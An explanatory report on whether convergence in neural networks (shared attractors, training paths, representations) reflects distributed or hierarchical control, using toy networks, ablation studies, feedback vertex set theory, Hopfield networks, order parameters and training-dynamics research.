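# Does convergence in neural networks show distributed or hierarchical structure?

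## What converges, and what distributed and hierarchical control mean

In research on artificial neural networks, convergence means that things that start out different become alike. Two networks that begin training from different random numbers may end up behaving in much the same way, and many different inputs to a single network may lead its activity into the same few patterns. The explanation could be distributed, with the whole network organising itself and no part in charge, or hierarchical, with a few parts controlling the rest. Deciding between these explanations requires clear definitions, because "convergence", "control" and "hierarchy" each have several meanings in this literature.

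A neural network takes in numbers that represent an image or a stretch of text and passes them through many connected units, usually layer by layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The *weights* are the multipliers in those sums, and they stay fixed after training. The *activations* are the values the units produce, which depend on the input. A network with two hidden layers computes f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x)), where x is the input, each W is a table of weights and σ is the nonlinear function.

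A training program sets a neural network's weights. A *training run* starts with random weights and a set of examples, and a single number, the *loss*, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, changes all the weights at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. The *training trajectory* is the sequence of states the network passes through, recorded as either its weights or its predictions.

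A *component* is any physical part of a network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a unit, a layer, or an attention head. Attention heads are parts of transformers, the networks behind current language models, and carry information from one position in the text to another.

### Attractors, basins and fixed points

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls about, loses energy to friction and stops at the bottom. The bottom is a *fixed point* because a marble already there stays there. It is also an *attractor* because marbles from all nearby starting points end up there. The inside of the bowl is the attractor's *basin*, the set of starting points that lead to it. A marble balanced on top of an overturned bowl is also at a fixed point, but that point is not an attractor, because the slightest push sends the marble away for good. An attractor can also be a whole cycle of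 states, such as the regular swing that a clock's pendulum returns to after a nudge.

This picture of convergence requires a rule that is applied repeatedly to its own results, and some networks have no such rule. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of network types, separates static networks, which turn an input into an output and keep no state, from dynamical ones, whose internal state h follows an update h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)). An ordinary image classifier that runs once per image is static, so its activations don't settle over time. Transformers generating text are among the sequence models that, in the survey's terms, admit a recurrent interpretation.

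Training always consists of repeated updates to the weights, which are its state, so we can ask whether it has attractors even when the network is static. A recurrent network therefore involves two dynamical systems, one that changes its weights during training and one that changes its activations during use. An attractor in one is not by itself evidence about the other.

### Four kinds of convergence

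The first kind of convergence to appear during training is in the networks' trajectories. Researchers record the predictions of several networks at many points in training and check whether the networks pass through the same states. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports that networks with many different architectures, sizes and training methods stay on the same low-dimensional surface within the much larger space of possible predictions. Different architectures still follow distinguishable paths along that surface.

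The final weights of separately trained networks converge only in a weak sense. Each network is a point in a space with one axis per weight. According to Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, several groups found simple curves from one network to another along which the training loss stays close to zero. This is called *mode connectivity*. Researchers had previously pictured the networks at the bottoms of isolated valleys, separated by high loss. The networks share a connected region of low loss, but they can remain far apart, and the networks along the curve make different predictions on new inputs.

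A third kind concerns *representations*, the patterns of activation that inputs produce at some depth in the network. Wilson explains a learned representation as a learned sense of similarity. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may differ in nearly every pixel, but a network that has learned to estimate the angle will give them nearby activations in its deep layers. Two networks have similar representations when they place the same inputs close together, and they can do this with very different weights. For example, reordering the units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to another point in weight space without changing the function it computes.

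The fourth kind of convergence, and the closest to the marble, occurs when activations settle while a network is in use. Al Mubasher and Awad, for example, describe a class of models whose internal state z* is defined as a solution of z* = F(z*, x), which makes it a fixed point for the input x. The equation alone does not make z* an attractor, as the marble on the overturned bowl shows. Unlike the other three kinds, this one concerns a single network, so finding that one network always settles into a certain state is no evidence that a second would settle into the same one.

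### What it takes to control a network

Control is *distributed* when the outcome depends on many components, each with a small effect. It is *hierarchical* when a few components set what the rest of the network does. Many arrangements fall between the two. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which examines how a language model assembles a word from its fragments, describes a layer where three attention heads jointly dominate. Copying one head's activity from one run to another closed 17% of the gap between the runs, and copying the other two heads' activity closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, more than the sum of their separate effects. The layer's attention as a whole closed 53%, with the remainder spread thinly across the other heads.

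Some cases are far more lopsided. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked the units of 21 language models by how strongly each reacted to noise in the input, then set them to zero one after another until the model's text prediction broke down. In a model with 72 billion parameters, zeroing three of 1.1 billion units was enough. When another large model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after it lost one unit, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three. Some models took more, with still very small counts of 23 units in one and 28 in another.

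Qin and colleagues showed that those units are necessary, but not that they control the network. Hierarchical control also requires that the units steer, so that changing their state changes what the rest of the network does in some orderly way. A fuse, for example, is necessary for a house's lights to work but doesn't determine which lamps are on. Units can also steer without being necessary. Qin and colleagues cite work on "super-neurons" that strongly steer a model's behaviour when researchers amplify them, though silencing them has only a modest effect.

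### Other things called hierarchy

Neuroscientists have long had trouble with the word "hierarchy". Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, count at least four uses and mention control, or dominance, as a further one. Two of the others are common in writing about artificial networks and are easy to confuse with control.

One sense of "hierarchical" is processing in stages. Every deep network is hierarchical in this sense, since each layer works on the output of the layers before it. This does not give the last layer control over the others. Within a single pass it cannot affect any earlier layer, so it has the least influence inside the network. In brains, which have feedback, an area's place in the processing order can also differ from its rank by influence. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, give the example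 of V4, an area of the visual cortex involved in colour and complex shapes. V4 sits in the middle of the visual system by stage of processing, but its influence, judged from the wiring of the macaque brain, ranks first of all areas on two of three standard measures of centrality and seventh on the third. Even the order of stages can be uncertain. Hilgetag and Goulas report that hundreds of thousands of orderings are equally consistent with the data on the cortical layers where visual connections start and end.

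In its other use, "hierarchy" means that slow variables govern fast ones. *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* describes the visual system this way, with forward connections that excite their targets quickly and feedback from higher levels that adjusts them more slowly. Engineers can build the same arrangement into a network by updating one part less often than another. But a slow variable may simply be an average of the fast ones, so it takes experiments, not just a difference in speed, to show whether it governs them.

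### Few directions, many components

Much of the evidence in this field takes the form "this behaviour depends on only a few directions", which readers often misread as "a few components". The activations at some point in a network are a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional space. A *direction* is a pattern across that list, treated as one axis of the space. The activity's position along that axis is a single number, but every unit may contribute to it.

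Transformers make the distinction concrete because all their components add their outputs to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream. If e is the stream's starting content and Δ₁, Δ₂, … are the components' additions, the stream is x = e + ΣΔ, and its extent along a direction u is u·x = u·e + Σ(u·Δ). Suppose a thousand components each add 0.01 along u, for a total of 10. Removing one of them lowers the total by only 0.1%, so an experimenter would conclude that it hardly matters. But removing the direction u from the stream eliminates all thousand contributions at once.

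In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights to measure how closely each component's output aligns with what later components take in. Pooling these measurements over all the heads identified a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2 model. In six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting those two dimensions destroyed 82–96% of the ability to copy a token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This shows that the channel is narrow, but it does not show how many heads feed it. In the experiments on components, Wang knocked out a whole community of heads, which removed 94.7% of the copying.

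*Beyond Components* (2025) finds several overlapping directions with different functions inside a single attention head, so a head is not a natural unit of function either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into functional pieces and finds that most of the pieces it examines have some weight in every head of their layer. The paper rightly treats this as indirect evidence of distributed computation, because a weight can be present without having much effect.

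### Three explanations for the same observation

If several networks converge in one of the four senses, *distributed control* is a natural first guess at the explanation, because each training step adjusts all the weights together and the procedure doesn't put any part in charge of the others. Many parts could jointly produce a collective variable that in turn governs them, which physicists call an order parameter, and networks with different parts could share that variable. Ablation experiments, which remove components to see what changes, lend some support. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites findings that 70–90% of the heads in the language model BERT can be removed with little loss. It adds that a few heads are critical, which could equally be evidence for hierarchical control.

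The best argument for *hierarchical control* is that researchers have found small groups of components that steer a model's output. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of "language-specific neurons", a small set concentrated in the first and last layers of multilingual models. Switching them on or off changes the language in which the model writes. If control generally worked like this, convergence would be easy, because two networks would need to match only in their few controlling parts and the rest would follow.

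The third candidate is a *shared cause*, something outside the networks' internal organisation that makes them alike, such as the data, the architecture or a common starting model. The argument for it is that drastically changing the learning procedure can still give similar results. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers guessed weights at random until the loss fell below a threshold, and the resulting networks could generalise to new examples about as well as normally trained ones. Similar accuracy is a weak form of likeness, but explaining it doesn't require an account of how networks organise themselves during training.

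Code models tend to write Python when the prompt leaves the language open. Kumar and colleagues found this preference, though slight, in 12 of 15 pairings of a model with a rival language. They suggest that the models share it probably because Python is abundant in training data. When they searched for the components responsible, the sets they extracted had no structure in common across models and sat at widely different depths. Few of those sets outperformed random ones of the same size, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Still, it shows that a shared preference is little evidence of a shared mechanism.

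Shared training data may explain why ten models have the same behavior, but it doesn't show whether that behavior depends on a handful of components or on thousands in each model. Only interventions on the components can settle that.

If a small group of components carries a model's preference for Python, a team that works in Rust could redirect the model while it runs, without retraining it. If not, Kumar and colleagues advise spending the effort elsewhere. When their search allowed 12 components, 1 of 15 settings yielded a group that beat random controls, and when it allowed 40, 6 did. Whether a small group is responsible also matters for any other behaviour that someone wants to detect or remove. Directions complicate this question because a monitor can track one direction at one point in the stream even if thousands of units contribute to it, but repairing any one of those units would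 achieve almost nothing.

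## How two differently wired networks can share one attractor

An attractor alone can't show whether control in a network is distributed or hierarchical, because networks with very different wiring can have identical attractors.

### Two networks of 100 units

Two invented networks, A and B, are simple enough to check with a calculator. Each has 100 units, and xᵢ is the activity of unit i. Activity fades towards zero unless something drives it. The drive passes through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In A, the drive comes from m, the mean activity of all 100 units, while in B it comes from unit 1 alone.

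- A: dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + tanh(b·m)
- B: dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + tanh(b·x₁)

Here dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which the activity changes, and b is the connection strength, which is 2 in both networks. A connects every unit to every unit, which takes 10,000 connections. B has only 100, all starting from unit 1, including one that leads back to unit 1.

At a fixed point nothing changes, so the right-hand side must be zero for every unit. In A that means xᵢ = tanh(2m) for all i. Every unit therefore has the same value x, which is also the mean m, so x = tanh(2x). The same reasoning gives the same equation for B. The solutions are 0, +0.9575 and −0.9575. The zero state is like the marble balanced on the overturned bowl, and the other two states are attractors.

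A network's behavior near an attractor depends on its Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of a small change in unit j on the rate of change of unit i. In both networks, the decay adds −1 to each diagonal entry, and the connections add a total of 2(1 − 0.9575²), or about 0.166, to each row. In A this total is spread equally over the row's 100 entries, while in B it all goes to the first entry.

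An eigenvector of the Jacobian is a pattern of disturbance that keeps its shape as it shrinks or grows, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which it does so. In both A and B, 99 eigenvalues are −1 and one is about −0.834, so every small disturbance dies away, but one pattern dies away slightly more slowly than the rest. In both networks, that slower pattern displaces all 100 units by equal amounts.

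### Which units can move the state

That slow pattern is a *right eigenvector*. The same eigenvalue has a *left eigenvector*, which gives each unit a weight. The size of a push on a unit times that unit's weight is the size of the slow pattern it produces. In A, every unit has a weight of 1/100, so a push of 0.1 on any unit produces the slow pattern at a size of 0.001. In B, unit 1 has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have a weight of 0, so a push of 0.1 on unit 1 produces the pattern at a size of 0.1, while a push on unit 7 affects only unit 7.

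The right eigenvector shows which units take part in a shared movement, and the left one shows which units can start it. In A the two are the same because any two units affect each other equally. In B they differ because the wiring is one-way. A researcher can readily find the right eigenvector from recordings of activity, but finding the left one requires the wiring, or disturbances that reach the units separately.

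Larger interventions show the same difference. Suppose both networks are in the positive state and we silence unit 1 by holding it at zero. In A, the other units lose about a hundredth of their drive and fall from 0.9575 to about 0.9555, while in B they lose all of it and fall to 0. Ablation experiments on trained networks also silence units, and they can mislead if they test only one unit at a time. No single unit of A seems to matter, but silencing 30 units lowers the others to about 0.81, and silencing 45 lowers them to about 0.50. Once half the units are silent, the attractor no longer exists.

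The two networks also have different basins of attraction, even though they share the same attractors. If unit 1 starts at −1 and the other 99 units start at +0.5, A ends in the positive state and B in the negative one. Averaging A's 100 equations gives dm/dt = −m + tanh(2m), where m is the mean of the units, and B's first equation has the same form, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(2x₁). In both equations the variable goes to +0.9575 from any positive start and to −0.9575 from any negative start, and the other units follow. A's final state therefore depends on the sign of the initial mean, which is 0.485 here, while B's depends only on the initial sign of unit 1.

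### What the wiring diagram can settle

Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics and control at feedback vertex sets. I*, proved a theorem that bears on how much of this someone could tell from the wiring diagram alone, without knowing b or the function tanh. A *feedback vertex set* is a set of units whose removal leaves no path along the connections from any unit back to itself. The theorem applies when activity stays within bounds and each unit's activity decays if nothing sustains it. If someone forces the units in a feedback vertex set to behave as they do in a chosen attractor, the whole network goes to that attractor from any starting point, whatever functions link the units.

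*Controlling complex dynamical systems based on the structure of the networks* (Mochizuki, 2023) gives the full proof, which works through the network one unit at a time. It compares two runs that start differently but have the same forced values. Since the remaining units contain no loop, they can be ordered so that each receives input only from forced units and units earlier in the order. For the first unit, the difference w between the two runs follows dw/dt = −a·w plus a term for differences in its inputs, where a is always positive. Its inputs are the same in both runs, so w shrinks to zero. The next unit's inputs then become the same too, and the argument repeats for each remaining unit. The two runs therefore converge, and if the forced values come from an attractor, they converge to that attractor.

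Conversely, if a set of units leaves even one loop intact, then for some choice of functions that loop can settle in more than one way, and forcing the set doesn't determine which.

In A, any two units drive each other, forming a loop, so removing every loop means removing any 99 of the 100 units. In B, removing unit 1 is enough. Unit 1's connection to itself counts as a loop because its self-excitation can outweigh the decay, whereas in A a unit's own share of the mean is far too small to do so.

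These numbers are needed to guarantee control for every possible choice of functions. With A's actual functions, holding 17 units at −0.9575 moves the other 83 from the positive state to the negative one, but holding 16 is not enough. Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, found a similar gap in a model of the genes that lay out the segments of a fruit fly embryo. The feedback vertex set method required controlling 52 nodes, but controlling 16 was enough in that model.

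Biologists have tested the theorem on living sea squirt embryos. A network of 92 genes and signals determines which tissue each cell becomes, and Mochizuki reports that five of them make up a feedback vertex set. His collaborators forced these five on or off in all 32 combinations and obtained six of the seven tissue types, but never muscle. Mochizuki's group suspected that the network diagram was missing a connection. They looked for single connections that would enlarge the set and found that one of these exists, which added a sixth gene to the set. In a pilot experiment, switching that gene on and the other five off produced muscle markers.

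Engineers know the wiring of artificial networks exactly, but a standard recurrent layer connects every unit to every other, so the smallest feedback vertex set is all the units but one, or all of them, whatever the network has learned. If B's missing connections were added with a strength of one billionth, B would behave almost exactly as before, but the theorem would now require 99 units. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* argues more generally that methods for predicting control must combine the wiring with how the units respond.

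The number of nodes needed to control a network also depends on what "control" means. Zañudo and colleagues compared the feedback vertex set with structural controllability, an older method that approximates the network with linear equations and finds how many nodes are needed to drive it into any state, not just into its attractors. For gene regulatory networks, structural controllability gave 75–96% of the nodes and the feedback vertex set gave 1–18%. For the social trust networks they examined, structural controllability gave the smaller share.

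A network can have a feedback vertex set of one unit without being hierarchical. In a ring of three units, each driving the next, any single unit forms a feedback vertex set, and none has more influence than the others. B is hierarchical because unit 1 drives the other units and they don't drive it.

A single pass through a feedforward network, such as an image classifier, contains no loops, so its smallest feedback vertex set is empty and it has no alternative attractors. Zañudo and colleagues extended the theorem to networks with source nodes, which receive nothing from the rest of the network, by requiring control of those nodes as well. For a feedforward pass, the extended theorem reduces to the fact that fixing the input fixes the output, which is true of any function. It doesn't help explain why Qin and colleagues could wreck a language model's predictions by zeroing three units.

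### Memories with and without units of their own

Network A is close to a very small version of the network in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), which stores memories as attractors and recovers a whole memory from a damaged or partial copy. Each unit is either on or off. To store a memory, the storage rule adds 1 to the connection between each pair of units that are in the same state in that memory, and subtracts 1 if they are in different states. The network then updates its units one at a time in random order, switching a unit on if its total input is above zero and off if it is below.

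The stored states are stable because many small contributions add up. When a network of 100 units is in a stored state with about 50 units on, each of those 50 contributes 1 towards keeping any given unit at its stored value. The other memories contribute more or less at random. With ten memories in the network, their combined effect is typically about 21 and rarely outweighs the total of 50. Hopfield put the chance of an error in any one unit at 0.9%. The network can hold about 0.15 memories per unit before recall becomes badly unreliable.

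Losing one unit removes about one contribution in fifty, so every memory should survive, slightly weakened. Hopfield described the network's collective properties as only weakly sensitive to the failure of individual devices. He also replaced every connection with its sign, +1 or −1, discarding its strength. A network of 100 units with nine memories then made about as many errors as the original did with twelve. Two networks with different weights can therefore store much the same memories, even when both are distributed.

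Sharing connections also causes problems. In one of Hopfield's simulations, with 30 units and five memories, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored memory, but about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Zemel and Mozer (1999), in *A Generative Model for Attractor Dynamics*, attribute such spurious attractors, along with badly shaped basins, to each connection helping to encode several attractors. They designed a *localist* network, in which each attractor has its own unit.

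In this design, attractor unit i has a stored pattern wᵢ. If the network's state is y, the unit's activity is exp(−|y − wᵢ|²/2σ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all attractor units. Here σ sets how far a pattern's pull reaches. The full version also weights each attractor by its strength. The closer the state is to a pattern, the more active that pattern's unit. The state then moves towards the stored patterns in proportion to their units' activity. This makes the nearest pattern's unit more active still, and the process repeats until the state settles.

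Zemel and Mozer report that this network's dynamics resemble those of distributed attractor networks. In *Localist Attractor Networks* (2001) they add that it has few spurious attractors and reproduces some effects known from psychology, such as settling faster into a recently visited state. But damage would affect the two designs very differently. Deleting one attractor unit removes its term from the sum and erases one memory without affecting the others, whereas deleting a unit from Hopfield's network erases no memories but makes all of them slightly less reliable.

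Forcing one attractor unit on and the rest off can move the state to any memory, depending on which unit is chosen, so these units have a great deal of influence. In normal running, however, the state determines which attractor units are active. All the influence passes through the attractor units, but the other units help determine what that influence is, so it would be premature to call the attractor units controllers in the sense in which unit 1 controls B.

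Yudkowsky (2008), in *Neural Categories*, uses a similar contrast to discuss how people sort things into kinds. He invents "bleggs", which are typically blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium, and "rubes", which are typically red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. In his first network, each of these five features connects directly to the other four, and the connections grow stronger between features that often occur together. When the network is given an egg-shaped, furry, reddish purple object, activity passes back and forth until the network settles into predicting that the object glows and contains vanadium. No unit represents "blegg", so the category exists only as an attractor.

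His second network connects each feature only to a central unit for the category. The observed features set the central unit, which then sets the unobserved features. This takes one step, whereas the first network has to settle, and 100 features need only 100 connections instead of 4,950. The second network also avoids a kind of double counting in the first, where the suspicion that an object glows supports the belief that it contains vanadium, which in turn supports the suspicion that it glows.

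The two networks give the same answers for ordinary bleggs and rubes, but differ for objects that break the pattern. Suppose red objects never glow, but red furry objects are otherwise like bleggs. The first network can represent this with one strong negative connection between colour and glow. The second can't, because it has no direct connection between them. Yudkowsky thought the extra connections added little in practice and guessed that the brain is closer to the second network. Years later, a reader objected that the cortex probably looks more like a sparsely connected version of the first. The reader also argued that the old preference for hierarchical circuits had become less convincing since 2015, when ResNets, deep networks whose layers each make only a small change to what they receive, became influential. Another reader replied that both arrangements can coexist. None of them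 had a decisive experiment, so the exchange is better evidence of how intuitions have shifted than of how brains work.

According to one comment on the essay, features usually go together because they share a cause. For example, one geological process might produce bleggs and another rubes. A central unit in a network would then correspond to a central cause in the world. If several separately trained networks all developed such a unit, the geology would explain the similarity, even though each network really did have a central unit.

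### Order parameters and circular causality

So far this report has treated the two explanations as alternatives for the same network. The physicist Hermann Haken, founder of a theory of self-organisation called synergetics, argued that in some systems the parts produce a collective variable that in turn governs them. His standard example is a layer of liquid heated from below. While the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, heat passes through and the liquid shows no pattern. Beyond a critical difference, the liquid turns over in regular rolls, and the motion of the molecules follows the rolls.

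Haken and Portugali (2016), in *Information and Selforganization*, explain how to find the collective variable. They start with the patternless state, calculate its Jacobian, and increase a control parameter, here the temperature difference, until an eigenvalue becomes positive. A pattern of disturbance then grows instead of dying away, and its size is the order parameter. According to the *slaving principle*, the order parameters determine what every part does close to such a threshold. In symbols, qₗ(t) = fₗ(ξ₁(t), …, ξ_M(t)), where qₗ is the state of part l and the ξs are the order parameters. There are usually far fewer order parameters than parts.

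Network A has a threshold of this kind, with the connection strength b as the control parameter. Around the zero state, 99 eigenvalues are −1 and one is b − 1. When b is below 1, all activity fades to zero. When b is above 1, the uniform pattern grows. Its size is the mean m, so m is the order parameter. The individual units follow the mean closely only near the threshold. At b = 1.1, disturbances of the mean near the attractor fade at a rate of about 0.18 and all others at a rate of 1, so the units can keep up as the mean changes. At b = 2, the rates are 0.834 and 1, and the units lag behind the mean.

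In *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, Haken (2017) illustrates *circular causality* with an audience that falls into rhythmic clapping. Each person claps along with a common beat, which is made up of everyone's clapping. This is not a paradox, because the claps at one moment make the beat that people hear, and that beat influences their next claps. Haken notes that many sociologists dislike his word for this influence, "enslavement", because people can decide for themselves, and he allows that an order parameter, such as the beat, can have a stronger or weaker influence.

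Both explanations are then true of A. Control is distributed over the units, since each contributes only a hundredth of the mean, but that single number also governs what all of them do. B also has an order parameter, x₁, but the influence isn't circular, because the other 99 units contribute nothing to x₁.

A serious objection to this reconciliation is that an order parameter describes a network but doesn't control it. The mean of A is only an average, so it has no effect beyond the effects the units have on each other. Network B shows why accurate description isn't evidence of control. After B has settled, its mean predicts every unit's activity perfectly, just as A's does, but moving that mean by pushing the 99 units that follow doesn't change where the network ends up.

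The mean of A, m, passes a stricter test: the network's final state depends only on how much an intervention changes m, not on how the intervention is spread over the units. Raising all 100 units by 0.01 raises m by 0.01, and so does raising one unit by 1. In both cases m then follows the same course, because its equation contains no other variable, and the network ends in the same state. This is a good reason to treat m as a cause, even though m is not a component of A and no single unit controls the network.

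Suppose the direct connections among the 100 units of A are replaced by a 101st unit that instantly computes their mean and sends it back to them. The original units still obey the same equations, with the same attractors and basins. But silencing the new unit brings all the others down to zero, whereas no single unit in the original A had that effect. The residual stream of a transformer lies somewhere between these two designs, since the sum is physically present but has no dedicated unit.

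## Training runs that follow the same path

Networks A and B had fixed weights. When training changes the weights, the question becomes whether a path shared by many training runs comes from how the networks organise themselves internally. Nobody can compare the runs weight by weight, because a network with 300,000 weights and one with 44 million don't share a weight space.

### Comparing runs by their predictions

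*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* avoids this problem by comparing what the networks predict. For each of N images, a network gives a probability to each of C classes. Together, these probabilities define a point in *prediction space*. The probabilities for each image must add up to 1, so the space has N(C − 1) dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that is 450,000 dimensions. Every network that classifies these images corresponds to a point in this space, whatever its design. Training usually starts near a point called ignorance, where every class has a probability of 1/10 for every image, and moves toward truth, where the correct class has a probability of 1 for every image.

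The Bhattacharyya distance between networks u and v is the average over all images of −ln Σ√(p_u(c)·p_v(c)), where p_u(c) is the probability u gives to class c and the sum runs over the classes. If u gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for an image, the distance for that image is 0.11 when v gives 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.51 when v gives 0.1 and 0.9. With ten classes, the distance between ignorance (equal probability for every class) and truth (probability 1 for the correct class) is 1.15. The logarithm is used because many other measures saturate in a space this large, making almost every pair of networks look equally far apart.

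Runs also differ in speed, so two of them could follow exactly the same path and still be far apart at step 1,000. The team therefore measured each network's progress by the position of its nearest point on the shortest curve from ignorance to truth, and compared networks that had made equal progress.

The main experiment had 2,296 training runs on CIFAR-10. The runs covered fully connected, convolutional, residual and attention-based networks, three optimisation methods, several learning rates and batch sizes, training with and without two common aids to generalisation, and ten random starting points. The team saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 points in prediction space.

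To find the shape that these points form, the team tabulated the distances between all pairs and looked for a few coordinates that would reproduce the table. Their method, InPCA, resembles ordinary principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variation they account for. Unlike in the ordinary method, a gap between two points along some InPCA coordinates reduces their squared distance. All the coordinates together reproduce the distances exactly. The first three preserved 76% of the table, by a measure called explained stress, and the first 50 preserved 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were 84% and 96%. For CIFAR-10 images that the networks had not trained on, they were 63% and 95%.

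Architecture affected a run's path the most, followed by the optimisation method. But even architecture made only a modest difference. Among the convolutional designs, networks at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average, less than a tenth of the distance from ignorance to truth. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of steps.

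Some runs left the path. About 1,500 points from 370 runs had the error rate of pure guessing but lay well away from ignorance, and over half of these networks later trained to zero error. The team also deliberately started some networks far from ignorance, for example by first training them on random labels. When these networks then trained on the true labels, their paths quickly merged with the others, so in this respect the shared path behaves somewhat like an attractor.

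None of the runs took the shortest curve from ignorance to truth. A network on that curve would improve on every image at the same rate, but real networks seem to learn easy images early and confusing ones late. To check this interpretation, the team built new coordinates from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of networks early in training and an average of networks late in training. These coordinates preserved the distances about as well as the original ones did. Much of the shared shape therefore comes from a common start, a common finish and a common order of learning easy and hard images.

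The weights behaved quite differently. When the team pooled runs of a single architecture from different random starts, no small set of directions in weight space captured them, and the share that the top few directions explained fell as they added more starts. (Whether separately trained weights share subspaces in some other sense is a different question.)

### Linear models follow it too

In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with linear models, which only take weighted sums of the pixels or of features that a fixed formula computes from the pixels. The linear models never fitted the training images perfectly, but they traced a similar surface. Coordinates calculated from the linear models alone placed the deep networks almost as accurately as those calculated from all the models.

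Linear models are simple enough to show why. Let r be the list of a model's errors on the n training examples, α the learning rate and K the matrix of similarities between examples, with entries Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ/n. Each training step updates the errors to r(t+1) = (I − αK)r(t), where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples, and each step multiplies the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ.

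Suppose the first three eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and α is 0.5. After 10 steps, training has removed 99.9% of the first pattern, 40% of the second and 5% of the third. After 100 steps, the second pattern is nearly gone too, but 61% of the third remains. Every run corrects the same patterns in the same order and moves almost entirely along the first few.

Data are called *sloppy* when their eigenvalues fall by a roughly constant factor from one to the next. The word comes from systems biology, where researchers found that many parameters of their models could vary enormously without affecting the fit to experiments. Mao and colleagues found sloppy spectra in photographs, text and recordings of birds.

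A low-dimensional surface requires more than sloppy data. Mao and colleagues split the spread of the training paths into a part from the correct answers, which all runs share, and a part from the random starting weights. The shared part dominates the leading dimensions, and the random part the rest. The surface therefore has fewer dimensions when the starting weights are small compared with the weights that would solve the task, and more when training lasts long enough for the random part to become noticeable. In one region of their calculations, where the solution's weights are at least about nine times the size of typical starting weights, fewer than three dimensions account for 95% of the variance.

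In the earlier study, the team also trained networks on artificial data, some of it sloppy and some with equal variation in every direction. When all the networks started near ignorance, ten dimensions captured 87% of the stress for both kinds of data. Starting weights that put networks near the same point can therefore make their training paths look alike even when the inputs have no special structure.

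Mao and colleagues conclude that the task, rather than any limit on what the networks can represent, keeps the surface low-dimensional. Deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images, so in principle they could reach almost any point in prediction space. The proofs cover only linear models and kernel machines, which predict by comparing examples with a fixed measure of similarity, so for deep networks the argument relies on their resemblance to these models. Architecture also matters in the kernel results, because each architecture can have its own table K. A mixed group of models stays on a low-dimensional surface only if the eigenvalues of all their tables fall quickly.

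The result weakens the case for both distributed and hierarchical control. A linear model has no hidden units that could organise themselves or control one another, and its error in each pattern shrinks independently of the rest. If such a model follows nearly the same path as a residual network, the path can't be evidence that the residual network has either kind of control. The residual network could still have either, but showing that would require other evidence. The result strengthens the shared-cause explanation, in which data, architecture and starting point all contribute to the path.

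### Learning in stages

A linear model's errors start shrinking immediately. Adding a hidden layer but no nonlinear function gives the network f(x) = W₂W₁x, which can still compute only weighted sums of its inputs. But this network learns in stages, with long plateaus in the loss and sudden drops between them. Andrew Saxe and others described these stages in 2014.

The training data determine what the network learns at each stage. The correlations between inputs and correct outputs break down into *modes*, each of which pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. In a collection of photographs, a strong mode might separate animals from vehicles, and a weaker one cats from dogs. Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network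 Architectures*, give the general equations. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the two layers start in balance, these equations reduce to

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale of training. Growth is slow at first because a is small, speeds up as a increases, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, the mode reaches half its strength at

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1).

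With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at 0.75τ and a mode of strength 1 at 2.30τ. At 0.75τ, the weaker mode has reached only 4% of its full strength, so the two appear as separate steps.

Runs that start from small random weights all learn well-separated modes in the same order. If both modes start ten times smaller, the strong one still reaches its halfway point first, at 1.04τ, and the weak one follows at 3.45τ. The weak mode would get there first only if it started above 0.18 while the strong one started at 0.01.

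This hierarchy is an order in time that the data determine, and it doesn't give any unit control over the others. Zhang and colleagues show that in such a network the weights of every hidden unit line up with the strongest mode during the first stage. In a wide network the mode is therefore a single direction that many units produce together.

Zhang and colleagues extend the account to convolutional networks and a simplified form of attention. They attribute the plateaus to *saddles*, places in weight space where the loss is level but not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle, then leaves it and moves quickly towards the next.

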